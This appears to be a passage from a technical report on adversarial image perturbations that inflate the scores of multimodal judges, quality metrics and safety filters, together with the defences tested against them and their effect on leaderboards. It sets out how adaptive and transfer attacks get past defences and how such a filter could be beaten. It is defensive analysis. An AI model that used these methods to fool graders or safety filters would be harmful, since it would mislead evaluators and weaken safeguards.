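Wang and colleagues tested four defences on Qwen2.5-VL-7B with VQAScore. Without a defence, the unaltered pictures averaged 75.4 out of 100. The table gives the average scores of the attacked pictures. For the last column, they included the transformations when optimising the attack.

| Defence | Simpler attack | Full attack | Full attack, allowing for transformations |
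|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 89.0 | 88.9 |
| JPEG compression | 79.6 | 87.1 | 91.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 79.7 | 84.9 | 90.1 |
| Random crop | 77.4 | 79.9 | 87.8 |
| Diffusion-based denoising | 77.2 | 79.3 | no result |

Cropping removed about two thirds of the rise from the ordinary full attack, and denoising removed slightly more. JPEG compression removed only 14%, although it had removed 63% of the rise from the simpler attack. A defence that works against one perturbation may therefore do little against another of the same size.

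When the attack took transformations into account, it still raised scores by 12.4 points despite cropping, nearly as much as the 13.6 points that the ordinary attack gained with no defence. Scores under JPEG compression and blur were even higher than without a defence. The optimisation may have fitted the perturbation better to transformed images than to the untransformed ones that an undefended judge receives.

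Wang and colleagues conclude that their attack can counteract standard defences. Their results support this for JPEG, blur and cropping, but they report no results for an adaptive attack on denoising, the defence that worked best against the ordinary attack. All the tests use one judge and one protocol. VQAScore depends directly on a probability, so the results may not carry over to written ratings.

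The comparison also lacks the scores of unaltered pictures under each defence. If cropping lowered every picture's score by four points, whether or not the picture had been attacked, it would seem to remove part of the attack's effect when it had not. Pictures altered by one of the weaker attacks are a rough substitute, because that attack raised the undefended average by only 0.3 points. They averaged between 75.6 and 76.2 under the four defences, so the defences probably had little effect on the average score. The defences could still have made individual scores less accurate by raising some and lowering others.

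A stronger transformation might remove more of the perturbation, but it might also lower the scores of unaltered pictures more. When Wang and colleagues blurred unaltered pictures as a separate control, the average VQAScore fell from 75.4 to 67.4. The blur they used as a defence was presumably much lighter.

A judge could also detect attacks by scoring each picture before and after cropping and flagging large drops. Cropping lowered the average score by 9.1 points with the ordinary attack but by only 1.0 with the adaptive attack, so this check would probably miss many adaptive attacks, where detection is most needed.

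Keeping the transformation secret helps less if attackers already optimise for similar ones. For example, a judge might crop its input at random, but M-Attack already accounts for such cropping.

### Random noise that the attacker does not expect

Adding random noise to the input is among the defences that need the least compute. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested it on LLaVA-1.5-7B with its standard CLIP encoder. The model captioned pictures and answered questions about them while an attacker with a budget of 8/255 tried to make its output wrong.

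Without a defence, the strongest attack lowered the average captioning score from 100.3 to 1.1 on CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches human-written ones. Question-answering accuracy fell from 54.5% to zero. When Malik and colleagues added Gaussian or uniform noise to each picture before the model read it, performance under attack rose to levels they describe as comparable with robust models, and performance on unattacked pictures stayed largely intact. "Comparable" could mean a wide range of scores, since the models with adversarially trained encoders scored from about 7 to 44 on captioning under the same attack.

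In the main setting, the attacker has the model's architecture, weights and gradients but doesn't know about the noise applied to the picture beforehand. Malik and colleagues call this a black-box setting, but in this report's terms it is a non-adaptive white-box attack.

They also tried an attacker who expects noise and averages the attack's objective over several noisy copies, and noise still helped substantially. But they state that the improvement does not extend to fully white-box adaptive attackers, and recommend noise only as a practical defence against less informed ones. If an averaging attack uses too few copies at each step, its gradient estimate is noisy, and it may fail for lack of compute rather than because the model is safe.

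To see why noise helps, Malik and colleagues compared the visual features of attacked images with those of the originals. The average cosine similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.71 as the noise increased, so the noise undid part of the shift caused by the attack. With one of their adversarially trained models, the similarity was already about 0.95 without noise, and adding noise made little difference.

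Too much noise, blur or compression damages performance on unattacked pictures. In a separate test, Malik and colleagues applied these and other common corruptions to such pictures at five levels of severity. Between the mildest and the most severe level, LLaVA's captioning score fell by 34% for Gaussian noise, 27% for out-of-focus blur and 11% for JPEG compression. A developer therefore has to choose a strength that disrupts adversarial perturbations but leaves the picture readable.

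Warning the model in its prompt that the image might contain an adversarial perturbation helped only marginally under the strong attack. Hwang and colleagues found much the same for visible edits.

These experiments measure damage to captions and answers, and Malik and colleagues did not test a judge. Noise might more easily disrupt an attack meant to raise a judge's score, because the perturbation has to push the output in one particular direction. But even if the noise removed most of the effect, many small increases in score would still be useful to a contestant.

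Random defences also make grading less repeatable. If the noise changes a judge's score from one run to the next, an attacker who can resubmit the same file may keep the highest score. Averaging over many noisy copies reduces this variation, but the judge must run once for each copy.

### A larger comparison on quality metrics

The broadest comparison of defences so far covers image-quality metrics. In *Guardians of Image Quality*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2024) tested 25 defences on seven metrics against 14 attacks. Seventeen of the defences alter the picture before the metric scores it. The non-adaptive attacks targeted the metric alone, while for the adaptive attacks the researchers built the defence into the metric so that gradients could pass through both.

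They measured the remaining error as

shift = average of |f(P(x′)) − f(x)| / range of f

where f is the metric, P the defence, x the original picture and x′ the attacked one. This counts errors that the defence itself introduces as well as those left by the attack. They also measured the rank correlation between the metric's scores and human ratings, where 1 means the same order.

| Defence | Correlation, no attack | Shift, non-adaptive | Shift, adaptive | Correlation, adaptive |
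|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.748 | 60% | – | – |
| Mirror image | 0.768 | 10% | 88% | 0.356 |
| Resizing | 0.688 | 14% | 81% | 0.241 |
| Random noise | 0.707 | 17% | 56% | 0.567 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.569 | 18% | 49% | 0.278 |
| Smooth version of JPEG | 0.729 | 12% | 32% | 0.651 |
| Diffusion-based denoising | 0.566 | 17% | 28% | 0.466 |
| Cropping | 0.706 | 16% | 22% | 0.441 |
| Rotation | 0.667 | 11% | 19% | 0.502 |

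Mirroring shows most clearly why adaptive tests matter. Flipping a picture from left to right takes almost no time and hardly changes its quality, and it reduced the shift from 60% to 10%. Many perturbations evidently depend on exact pixel positions. But when the attacker knew about the flip and mirrored the perturbation too, the shift reached 88%.

A flip the attacker knows about shouldn't make an attack stronger, so the rise from 60% to 88% probably reflects differences between the two sets of tests. This makes 88% the better baseline for the other adaptive results. Cropping, rotation and denoising still reduced the shift considerably from that baseline. Resizing barely reduced it, which agrees with the earlier calculation that an attacker who knows the resizing rule can keep the full first-order rise.

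A small shift doesn't guarantee a useful ranking. Under adaptive attack, cropping had one of the smallest shifts, but its correlation with human ratings was only 0.441. The smooth version of JPEG had a larger shift and the best correlation in the table, 0.651. Correlation may matter more for a leaderboard, which depends mainly on the order of the pictures.

The comparison also includes the defences' accuracy losses and running times, which are missing from the tests on Qwen. Blurring reduced the correlation on unattacked pictures from 0.748 to 0.569, probably because blur is one of the faults that a quality metric should detect. It would reduce accuracy less for a judge checking whether a cow is present. Denoising reduced accuracy by a similar amount to blurring and took about 2.6 seconds per picture, while mirroring took about a hundredth of a millisecond.

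Ordinary JPEG compression has no adaptive result because the adaptive tests covered only defences with usable gradients. The smooth version's shift rose from 12% to 32% when the attack took it into account, which suggests that ordinary JPEG would also weaken. Denoising's shift rose from 17% to 28% in the same adaptive tests. Wang and colleagues have no adaptive result for denoising, but such a test might also have shown it to be weaker, though perhaps not useless.

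The results behind all these averages vary widely between attacks and metrics. For the adaptive attack on mirrored pictures, Gushchin and colleagues report a spread of 57 percentage points around the 88% average. They conclude that no defence works in every scenario.

The benchmark dates from 2024 and includes no preference reward model or multimodal judge. It still accepts new entries, and proposals such as *FS-IQA* and *BiRQA* have appeared since. There are far fewer results for judges, covering four defences tested on one model.

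### Randomised smoothing

Tests against known attacks can't rule out a better one. Randomised smoothing, which Xiaosen Wang and colleagues used in their comparison of pixels and words, gives a mathematical limit instead. It replaces a score s between 0 and 1 with its average over pictures with added Gaussian noise:

R(x) = average of s(x + z), where each entry of z has mean 0 and standard deviation σ

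For any perturbation δ, however the attacker found it,

R(x + δ) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(R(x)) + ‖δ‖₂/σ)

Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. The bound applies directly to VQAScore, which is a probability. An unbounded score, such as PickScore's, would first need rescaling or clipping.

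The bound comes from the scorer that would gain most from the perturbation δ, among all scorers with the same smoothed score for the original picture. Suppose that score is 0.60. The scorer that gains most gives 1 to the 60% of noisy pictures that lie furthest in the direction of δ, and 0 to the rest. Adding δ moves all the noisy pictures in that direction by ‖δ‖₂/σ standard deviations, so more of them cross the dividing line and score 1.

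For example, if σ = 0.25 and ‖δ‖₂ = 0.25, the perturbation's size equals one standard deviation of the noise. Φ⁻¹(0.60) is about 0.253, and Φ(1.253) is about 0.895, so the smoothed score can rise from 0.60 to at most about 0.895.

That is a large possible rise for a tiny perturbation. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 picture, a ‖δ‖₂ of 0.25 changes each value by about a sixth of one step, which is so small that it is lost when the picture is saved as an ordinary image file. The same perturbation size could instead change about 4,060 of the values (2.7%) by one full step each.

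At ε = 8/255, every value can change by eight steps, and

‖δ‖₂ can reach 8/255 × √150,528 ≈ 12.2

With σ = 0.25, this is almost 49 standard deviations. The upper limit on the score is indistinguishable from 1, so the bound is uninformative. Even a change of one step at every value gives about six standard deviations and a limit very close to 1. Restoring the one-standard-deviation guarantee at 8/255 would require σ = 12.2. The noise would then have a typical size of 12 times the whole pixel range, which would make any picture unrecognisable.

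The worst-case scorer in the argument is artificial, though, and smoothing may protect a real judge much further than the mathematics guarantees. That extra protection has to be tested with adaptive attacks, like any other defence.

Smoothing also takes a lot of computation, because estimating R requires scoring many noisy copies of the picture. With 1,000 copies, a standard worst-case calculation puts the estimate within about 0.06 of the true average with 99.9% confidence, but grading one picture then takes 1,000 runs of a judge that may have billions of parameters.

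Gushchin and colleagues tested six certified defences from this family on quality metrics. Four of them sort pictures into quality classes and guarantee that a picture's class won't change if the picture is altered by less than a certain amount. Two of these four, which use a diffusion model to remove the added noise before scoring, kept the average shift under attack to about 1%. Sorting scores into a dozen broad classes helps keep this figure low, because a change too small to move a picture into another class isn't counted. The tests used only ten pictures for each attack, and the four methods gave no class for 5% to 10% of pictures.

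The guaranteed distances were between 0.18 and 0.20. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for such guarantees, a distance of 0.20 spread evenly over a 512-by-384 benchmark image changes each value by less than a tenth of an 8-bit step.

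## Robust vision encoders and adversarially trained scorers

Developers can retrain the model so that small perturbations affect it less, instead of altering each picture before scoring it. In published tests, retrained vision encoders keep much of their performance under white-box attacks that reduce the performance of ordinary encoders to almost nothing. Those tests cover captioning, answering questions about images, judging similarity and detecting explicit pictures. Nobody appears to have tried the method on a preference reward model or a multimodal judge.

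### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small on the training images. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst version of each image within the budget:

choose θ to minimise the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where x is a training image and y the correct answer. The inner problem belongs to the attacker, who takes the weights as fixed and looks for the most damaging perturbation. The outer problem belongs to the developer, who takes that perturbation as fixed and adjusts the weights. Training alternates between the two on every batch, so the model always faces attacks computed against its current weights. This differs from Kim and Sim's training on the worst nearby reward, which changes the generator and leaves the scorer as it was.

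No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate the solution with a few steps of projected gradient ascent, each of which takes another pass through the network. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) say in *Double Visual Defense* that these steps often add five to ten times the computation of ordinary training. The approximation also gives no guarantee against stronger attacks.

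### Retraining only the vision encoder

Any perturbation passes through the vision encoder first, and many vision-language models use the same frozen encoder, CLIP. A robust replacement for CLIP could therefore protect all of them.

An early method, TeCoA, trained CLIP to classify perturbed images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) identifies two faults in this method. First, the training compares images only with the names of ImageNet's classes, so it can distort the encoder's response to everything else. Second, it uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the image vector, although a language model that receives the vector is also affected by its length.

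Their own method, FARE, needs no labels or text. With φ₀ for the original encoder, which stays fixed, and φ for the new one, it solves

choose φ to minimise the average of max ‖φ(x + δ) − φ₀(x)‖², subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The new encoder is trained to give a perturbed picture nearly the same vector that the original encoder gave the unperturbed one. Because the perturbation δ can be zero, a small loss also means that unperturbed pictures keep nearly their old vectors, so the rest of the model can use the new encoder without being retrained. FARE took two passes over ImageNet, or about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

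Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if the new vector lies within a distance d of the old one, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2d divided by the old vector's length. For example, if the old vector's length is 10 and d is 0.5, the similarity can change by up to 0.1. A change of that size may be harmless for telling a cat from a truck, but the average CLIP scores of decent image generators all fall within a range of about 0.1, so a scorer needs the two vectors to be much closer.

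*Sim-CLIP* (Hossain and Imteaj, 2024) uses cosine similarity instead of squared distance. It passes the clean and perturbed pictures through two copies of the encoder with shared weights and trains the two outputs to point in the same direction. To prevent the encoder from achieving this by giving every picture the same vector, it holds one output constant while adjusting the other, then swaps their roles.

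Unlike FARE's loss, Sim-CLIP's does not compare the encoder with the original CLIP. The encoder presumably stays close to CLIP because training starts from CLIP's weights and makes only two passes over ImageNet at a low learning rate. The loss also ignores vector length, one of the faults Schlarmann and colleagues found in TeCoA. Hossain and Imteaj still report better results than FARE's on most of their tests, but Malik and colleagues found Sim-CLIP slightly worse than FARE when they retrained both for larger input images.

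### What robustness costs on ordinary images

Training with a larger perturbation budget usually gives more protection but worse results on unaltered images. Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on four captioning and question-answering datasets. Its average score on unaltered images was 76.2 with ordinary CLIP, 71.1 with FARE trained at 2/255, and 65.0 with FARE trained at 4/255. Under attack at 4/255, the averages were 1.0, 20.1 and 26.3, respectively.

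At a training budget of 4/255, accuracy fell more on questions about writing in the picture (TextVQA, from 37.1% to 27.6%) than on general questions (VQAv2, from 74.5% to 68.3%). Much of a judge's work depends on fine detail, as reading small letters does.

Wang, Xie and colleagues show that much of this loss is avoidable. They trained a CLIP model adversarially from the start on more than five billion image samples. This took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. They then built a LLaVA model on it and, in some versions, continued adversarial training while teaching the model to follow instructions. The table compares versions with the same input resolution. The last column shows accuracy on VQAv2 under attack at 8/255, and the other results are for unaltered pictures. POPE tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, much like the questions in TIFA.

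| Model | VQAv2 | TextVQA | POPE | VQAv2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LLaVA | 76.6 | 46.1 | 85.9 | 0.0 |
| Robust encoder | 75.9 | 45.1 | 84.8 | 41.1 |
| Robust encoder, instruction training at 4/255 | 74.1 | 44.5 | 84.2 | 43.9 |
| Robust encoder, instruction training at 8/255 | 69.4 | 38.9 | 83.0 | 52.4 |

The 0.0 for ordinary LLaVA comes from a version with smaller input images. Going from 4/255 to 8/255 in instruction training raised the score under attack by 8.5 points but lowered scores by 4.7 points on ordinary VQAv2 questions and 5.6 points on TextVQA.

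These figures probably understate the loss caused by robustness itself. The robust encoder is larger than the ordinary one and was trained on different data, and both differences may have offset some of the loss. Its training also ended at 8/255, so the table has no model trained only at 4/255.

### Training the language model with a robust encoder

FARE has to keep its vectors close to CLIP's to stay compatible with existing models. Malik and colleagues dropped that restriction. They put LLaVA through its normal training with an encoder the same size as CLIP's that other researchers had trained adversarially on web-scale images and captions. The table shows averages over two captioning datasets (CIDEr) and four question-answering datasets (accuracy in per cent), before and after their strongest attack at 8/255.

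| Encoder and training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE, swapped in | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP, swapped in | 85.6 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 13.1 |
| Web-scale robust encoder, normal training | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| Web-scale robust encoder, adversarial training | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |
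| Ordinary CLIP, adversarial training | 54.8 | 0.8 | 36.5 | about 0 |

With normal training, the robust encoder beat FARE under attack by more than 28 CIDEr points on captioning and 11.7 percentage points on question answering. It also did better on unaltered images. The scale of the encoder's adversarial training seems to matter most. An encoder whose adversarial training used only ImageNet scored only 7.3 CIDEr on captioning under attack, even though the rest of LLaVA could adapt to it.

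Adversarial training of the language model added another 1.9 CIDEr points and 4.3 percentage points. The clean captioning score of 92.1 for that version comes from the paper's text, but its scores on the two datasets average 88.8, so clean captioning performance may have dropped more than the table suggests.

In the last row, adversarial training that started from ordinary CLIP nearly halved the clean captioning score and gave no protection. Results under a weaker attack at 8/255 also got worse, with captioning falling from 5.1 to 1.8. Wang, Xie and colleagues also tried this and got what they call a "completely crashed model". A likely reason is that a small perturbation can change ordinary CLIP's vectors so much that the language model no longer gets reliable information about the image, so training teaches it to rely less on the image. A developer who wants a robust judge should therefore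 start with the encoder.

Most of these attacks aim only to make the output wrong. Wang, Xie and colleagues also tried to force exact sentences, testing six sentences on ten images each. At 8/255, every attempt on ordinary LLaVA succeeded, compared with one of 60 on the version with FARE. Malik and colleagues used twice as many optimisation steps and larger input images, and report that attacks on FARE at 8/255 were largely successful, though their web-scale robust encoder still resisted. FARE's apparent safety at that budget may have depended on an attack that stopped too early. These results may also overstate how well the defence would protect a scorer, since a higher mark is easier to force than an exact sentence.

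Wang, Xie and colleagues also found that perturbations against robust models were easier to see and that, at 16/255, some contained faint fragments of the target sentence as written text. Robustness apparently pushed the attacker from invisible changes towards visible ones. That is progress, but Hwang and colleagues showed that writing on a picture can raise judges' scores too.

### Robust CLIP as a measure of similarity

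The closest test of a robust scorer compares its scores with human judgements. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) measured how alike two images look by the cosine similarity of their vectors. For each test item, people had chosen which of two pictures looked more like a reference picture. The metric agrees with them if it gives the chosen picture the higher similarity to the reference.

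The tests used two datasets of such choices. NIGHTS contains detailed synthetic images that differ in things like pose, object shape or number of items, while BAPPS contains small patches of photographs with various kinds of distortion. The attack changed the reference image by up to 4/255 to make the metric choose wrongly. The table shows the percentage agreement with people for one CLIP design and its robust versions, which were also trained at 4/255.

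| Encoder | NIGHTS, clean | NIGHTS, attacked | BAPPS, clean | BAPPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 87.2 | 0.0 | 68.2 | 0.0 |
| FARE | 90.6 | 74.3 | 74.0 | 19.0 |
| TeCoA | 92.3 | 81.9 | 74.1 | 26.8 |
| FARE, fine-tuned on NIGHTS | 95.3 | 85.6 | 74.9 | 30.2 |

Without fine-tuning, the robust versions of CLIP matched human judgments more often than ordinary CLIP, even on unaltered images. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses faint, meaningless patterns, making the encoder rely more on shape, as people do. The same models were less accurate at ordinary image classification, so the benefit depends on the task.

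Robustness was much weaker on BAPPS. On about four in five items, FARE either disagreed with people before any attack or could be made to disagree by one. The two damaged patches are often similar, so a small shift in the similarity scores may be enough to reverse the choice. An image judge has the same difficulty when it ranks two good pictures.

Croce and colleagues also tested a safety filter that gives each picture the label of its nearest match among 1,500 labelled examples. With ordinary CLIP, the filter recognised 91.6% of explicit pictures before an attack at 8/255 and 4.2% after it. With FARE, it recognised 92.2% before the attack and 75.0% after it. The attacker had the encoder's weights but not the labelled examples, and might do better with both. Still, this is good evidence that a robust encoder could protect a safety judge with little loss of accuracy.

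Similarity between two pictures is not the same as quality or agreement with a caption. Ganz and Elad's robust CLIP-JEM does compare pictures with text, but they did not train it on human preferences.

### The score an altered picture deserves

When a photograph of a cat becomes slightly grainy, a classifier should still label it a cat, but a quality metric should score it slightly lower. Training the metric to give the altered picture its original score therefore teaches it a small error. Asking people to rate every perturbed picture during training would be impractical.

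Gushchin and colleagues handled this by lowering the human rating in line with how much the perturbation changed the picture, measured by SSIM or LPIPS. They trained two quality metrics with perturbation budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. Using SSIM with a budget of 2/255 gave the best results. Larger budgets made the metrics less robust overall but improved their agreement with human ratings on unattacked pictures, the reverse of the usual pattern. Because the study covered only two metrics, it is weak evidence about the best budget for other scorers.

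*BiRQA* trains its metric to rank attacked pictures against unattacked ones instead of assigning them exact scores. Each training batch includes some unattacked pictures as anchors. If people rated an attacked picture between two anchors, training penalizes the metric only when it ranks the picture above the better anchor or below the worse one. Suppose, on a 10-point scale, the anchors' scores are accurate to 0.1, every attacked picture has an anchor within 0.25 of its rating on each side, and no attacked picture's score passes an anchor's score by more than 0.1 in the wrong direction. Then no score in the batch is wrong by more than 0.1 + 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.45. This bound doesn't extend to new pictures or stronger attacks.

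Under attacks not used in training, the method raised rank correlation with human ratings from 0.30–0.57 to 0.60–0.84. It improved on earlier defences by at most 0.05. *BiRQA* also needs an undamaged original for comparison, which a newly generated picture doesn't have. For metrics that don't need an original, *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) instead changes the network's structure to avoid the long training time.

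### Preference models and judges

Anchors would suit preference models well, because these already learn from comparisons. If people preferred x₁ to x₂, the ordinary loss is −log σ(s(x₁) − s(x₂)). An adversarial version could use

max −log σ(s(x₁) − s(x₂ + δ)), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

so that the preferred picture has to stay ahead however an attacker alters the other one. The original human choice would normally remain valid, since a faint perturbation rarely makes the worse picture better.

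No published image reward model seems to have been trained this way. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a reward model built on a 27-billion-parameter vision-language model and trained on about five million pairs of votes. It addresses reward hacking with a separate penalty for hacks the developers have already observed. The "adversarial reward" of Mao and colleagues also targets reward hacking by generators, not bounded perturbations.

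*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) did something similar for text. It searched for answers that were probably poor but that a reward model scored above a good ordinary answer. It then added about 1,000 of them to the training data as the rejected answers in pairs and trained a new model from scratch. After two rounds, the same attack no longer worked.

Developers couldn't use this approach unchanged for faint image perturbations. A poor text answer should score lower, but an imperceptibly altered image is about as good as the original, so labelling it as worse would train the scorer to detect one kind of perturbation instead of ignoring perturbations in general.

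### Small defects and small perturbations

The closest evidence on multimodal judges comes from captioning and question answering, but these tasks are less demanding. A model can caption a scene as a street with people and cars without noticing that one person has six fingers. A judge must notice the extra finger while ignoring a faint adversarial change across the whole image.

Part of this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose no perturbation within ε can change any picture's score by more than τ. If two pictures differ by at most 2ε at each pixel value, the picture halfway between them is within ε of both, so their scores can differ by at most 2τ. With ε = 8/255, this covers differences of up to 16 steps at every value, which is enough for visible grain in a clear sky. If τ is tiny, the scorer has to rate the grainy picture and the clean one almost equally.

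Allowing small changes to lower a score but not raise it wouldn't resolve the conflict between robustness and sensitivity to faint defects. If adding grain lowers a picture's score, removing the same grain is an equally small change that raises the score by the same amount. An attacker can therefore exploit any scorer that responds to faint grain, banding or compression damage. A perturbation budget close to the limit of what people can see, perhaps 2/255, would confine the conflict to defects that hardly matter.

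A malformed hand or a misspelled sign usually changes some pixel values by far more than 16 steps, so a robust scorer could in principle penalise it. Current robust encoders may still miss such faults because training has removed more detail than it had to. In one of Hossain and Imteaj's examples, the FARE version of LLaVA, given an attacked picture of a patient, left out the colour of the hospital bed and the patient's mask. The drop in TextVQA accuracy also suggests unnecessary loss of detail, since printed letters normally stand out clearly from their background. The much smaller drop with Wang, Xie and colleagues' encoder suggests that better training can preserve most of this detail.

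Existing material would allow a direct test. FARE already fits LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the two judges that Wang and colleagues attacked, so researchers could repeat those attacks with the robust encoder. PickScore's developers changed CLIP's weights, so researchers would need to apply FARE's training to PickScore's own encoder. They could then use Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs of clean and visibly flawed pictures to check whether the more robust scorers still detect the flaws.

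## What score inflation means for leaderboards and automated grading

Nobody has published a multimodal judge trained to resist faint perturbations, so leaderboards and automated graders use judges without that training. On a leaderboard, the damage from an inflated score depends on how far apart the contestants' scores are, who produces the images and what the organisers check.

### From points to places

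Suppose a generator trails a rival by 4.6 points out of 100, and its developer perturbs a share p of its images. If each perturbed image gains G points on average, the generator's overall score rises by p × G, so it overtakes the rival once

p > 4.6 / G

The table applies this to gains that Wang and colleagues measured with perturbations computed on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Judge | Protocol | Average gain | Share of images needed |
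|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, white-box | VQAScore | 13.6 | 34% |
| Qwen 32B, transfer | VQAScore | 11.4 | 40% |
| Qwen 32B, transfer | DSG | 5.6 | 82% |
| Qwen 32B, transfer | VIEScore | 4.6 | 99% |
| Qwen 32B, transfer | Fooling | 3.6 | never overtakes |
| GPT-5, transfer | T2I-CompBench++ | 0.7 | never overtakes |

The scoring protocol matters as much as the level of access. Against the larger Qwen, the developer would have to alter two in five images under VQAScore but nearly all under VIEScore. The largest gain on GPT-5 would not be enough even if the developer altered every image.

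The developer could also perturb more than the minimum number of images. In the white-box case, perturbing every image would turn the 4.6-point deficit into a 9-point lead. But altering only a third of them leaves most of the submission clean, so a spot check is less likely to find an altered image. A developer who can measure each image's gain would perturb the ones that gain most, and so would need fewer than the number in the table.

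### Gaps on current leaderboards

A gap of 4.6 points is large by current standards. *MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ranked 11 generators on how well they combine several reference pictures into a new one. Gemini-3-Pro judged the results by answering a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The top six scored 88.8, 85.1, 81.2, 78.8, 77.8 and 77.5, so an extra 4.6 points would lift second place to first, or sixth place to third. The best open model scored 51.3, so no gain in the table would lift it into the top six.

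*Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) compares 18 generators. On Chinese prompts, the top generator leads by 4.87 points, but nine of the 17 gaps between adjacent ranks are 0.7 points or less. An extra 4.6 points would move FLUX 2 Max from ninth place to second. For about half the generators, even a gain of 0.7 points, the figure from GPT-5, would be enough to move up at least one place, if that gain was more than chance and carried over to the benchmark's judge.

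Points on one benchmark aren't equivalent to points on another, though. Q-Judger, the judge for Qwen-Image-Bench, marks each picture on up to 56 features, giving 0 points for a fail, 60 for a pass and 100 for an excel. If all these marks counted equally, closing a gap of 4.87 points would mean changing about 8% of them from fail to pass, and closing a gap of 0.7 points would mean changing just over 1%. There seems to be no published attack on Q-Judger, so it's unclear how hard it would be to change that many marks.

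Pass-or-fail grading, such as a safety filter, judges each image on its own, not against competitors. Wang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-VL-7B rate 750 unsafe pictures using a short safety prompt. Their attack raised the average score from 27.9 to 83.3 out of 100, compared with 33.1 for random noise. An average of 83.3 means that at least two thirds of the pictures scored above 50. A user trying to get one picture past such a filter needs only one success and can discard the failures.

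### Who produces the pixels

The attack is simplest when contestants upload finished images. ImagenMuseum, a public gallery of generators' outputs, works this way. According to ImagenHub's *Submit to ImagenMuseum*, developers run their method on a fixed dataset and email a zip file of JPEG images. They must fix the random seed at 42, avoid hand-written prompt engineering and submit only methods they authored. These rules would not stop someone from altering the images before zipping them.

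The organisers of Qwen-Image-Bench generate the images themselves, which prevents contestants from editing the files, but contestants could still manipulate the images in other ways. Closed generators such as GPT Image 2 run on their developers' servers, so a developer could add a perturbation before returning the image. Because the benchmark's prompts are public, a dishonest developer could detect them and alter only those images. With open weights, the organisers control the whole computation, but the developer could have trained the generator to add one faint pattern to every image. In earlier tests, universal patterns of that kind raised scores on several quality metrics, usually by less than perturbations fitted to each image.

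A leaderboard's organiser can also compete on it. Alibaba created Qwen-Image-Bench and has three generators on the leaderboard, the highest in fifth place. There is no sign of manipulation, but other contestants have to trust that Alibaba treated every generator's images alike.

UniGenBench has a less formal arrangement, in which developers email the organisers, who help with the evaluation. It also publishes every generated image, so outsiders can score the same files with their own judge.

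Many contestants would have white-box access to the judge as well. Li, Hu and colleagues released Q-Judger's weights along with its prompts. *Everything in Its Place* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning in image generators, uses the open Qwen2.5-VL-72B as its main judge. An attacker could compute perturbations on that model directly. Because it is related to the two smaller Qwen models in the table above, an attacker could also try to transfer perturbations from the 7B version.

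### Manipulation of judges already in use

No one seems to have documented a case of someone using faint pixel changes to fool the judge of a public image leaderboard. The nearest case is "Drawing with LLMs", a contest on the machine-learning competition site Kaggle. Entrants wrote programs that turned a description into an SVG file, which stores a drawing as shapes, and models scored the result. In *SVG Diffusion*, the fourth-placed entrant, clarkkev, reports being the only one of the top five who didn't attack the scoring. The top two hid text in their drawings, and the third and fifth found ways to optimise the aesthetic score directly.

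The contest already had defences. Its scoring code cropped, compressed and blurred each drawing before grading, and penalised drawings in which a text reader found more than a few characters. The aesthetic score came from the LAION predictor, so the contest also served as an informal test of that predictor.

This is good evidence that contestants will attack an image scorer when a ranking is at stake. It is weaker evidence about imperceptible changes, because clarkkev gives no measure of how visible the hidden text or the optimised details were, and the account comes from a rival. Attacking a scorer is also hard to distinguish from optimising for it. For example, clarkkev's own entry used a generator trained with DRaFT, which follows the gradient of a reward.

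The lack of known cases on ordinary leaderboards is weak evidence that cheating is rare. A contestant who succeeded would have a high score and normal-looking pictures, just like an honest contestant with a good generator. Organisers rarely have a reason to look for perturbations, and cheats have a strong incentive to hide them. Benchmarks also tend to report averages, which can't show that a third of the images gained 14 points each. The Kaggle attacks came to light where top entrants often discuss their methods afterwards, a custom that companies selling image generators don't share.

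### Agreement with people

Developers usually justify using a judge by showing that it agrees with human raters. *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes one of the more careful checks. In its benchmark of 181 office tasks for computer agents, a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, decides from the record of each attempt whether the agent reached a set of checkpoints and finished the task. Two people independently graded attempts at 100 tasks, with 518 checkpoints. The judge's agreement with their consensus, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.87 on checkpoints and 0.83 on final results.

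Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance alone would give 50% agreement, a kappa of 0.87 means that the judge and the people agreed on 93.5% of the 518 checkpoints and differed on about 34.

That is reassuring only about ordinary attempts, because the sample came from ordinary agents and included no screenshots altered to mislead the judge. A judge that passed every attempt with an altered screenshot could have the same kappa. Kappa also counts wrongly failed and wrongly passed attempts alike, whereas an attacker needs only wrong passes.

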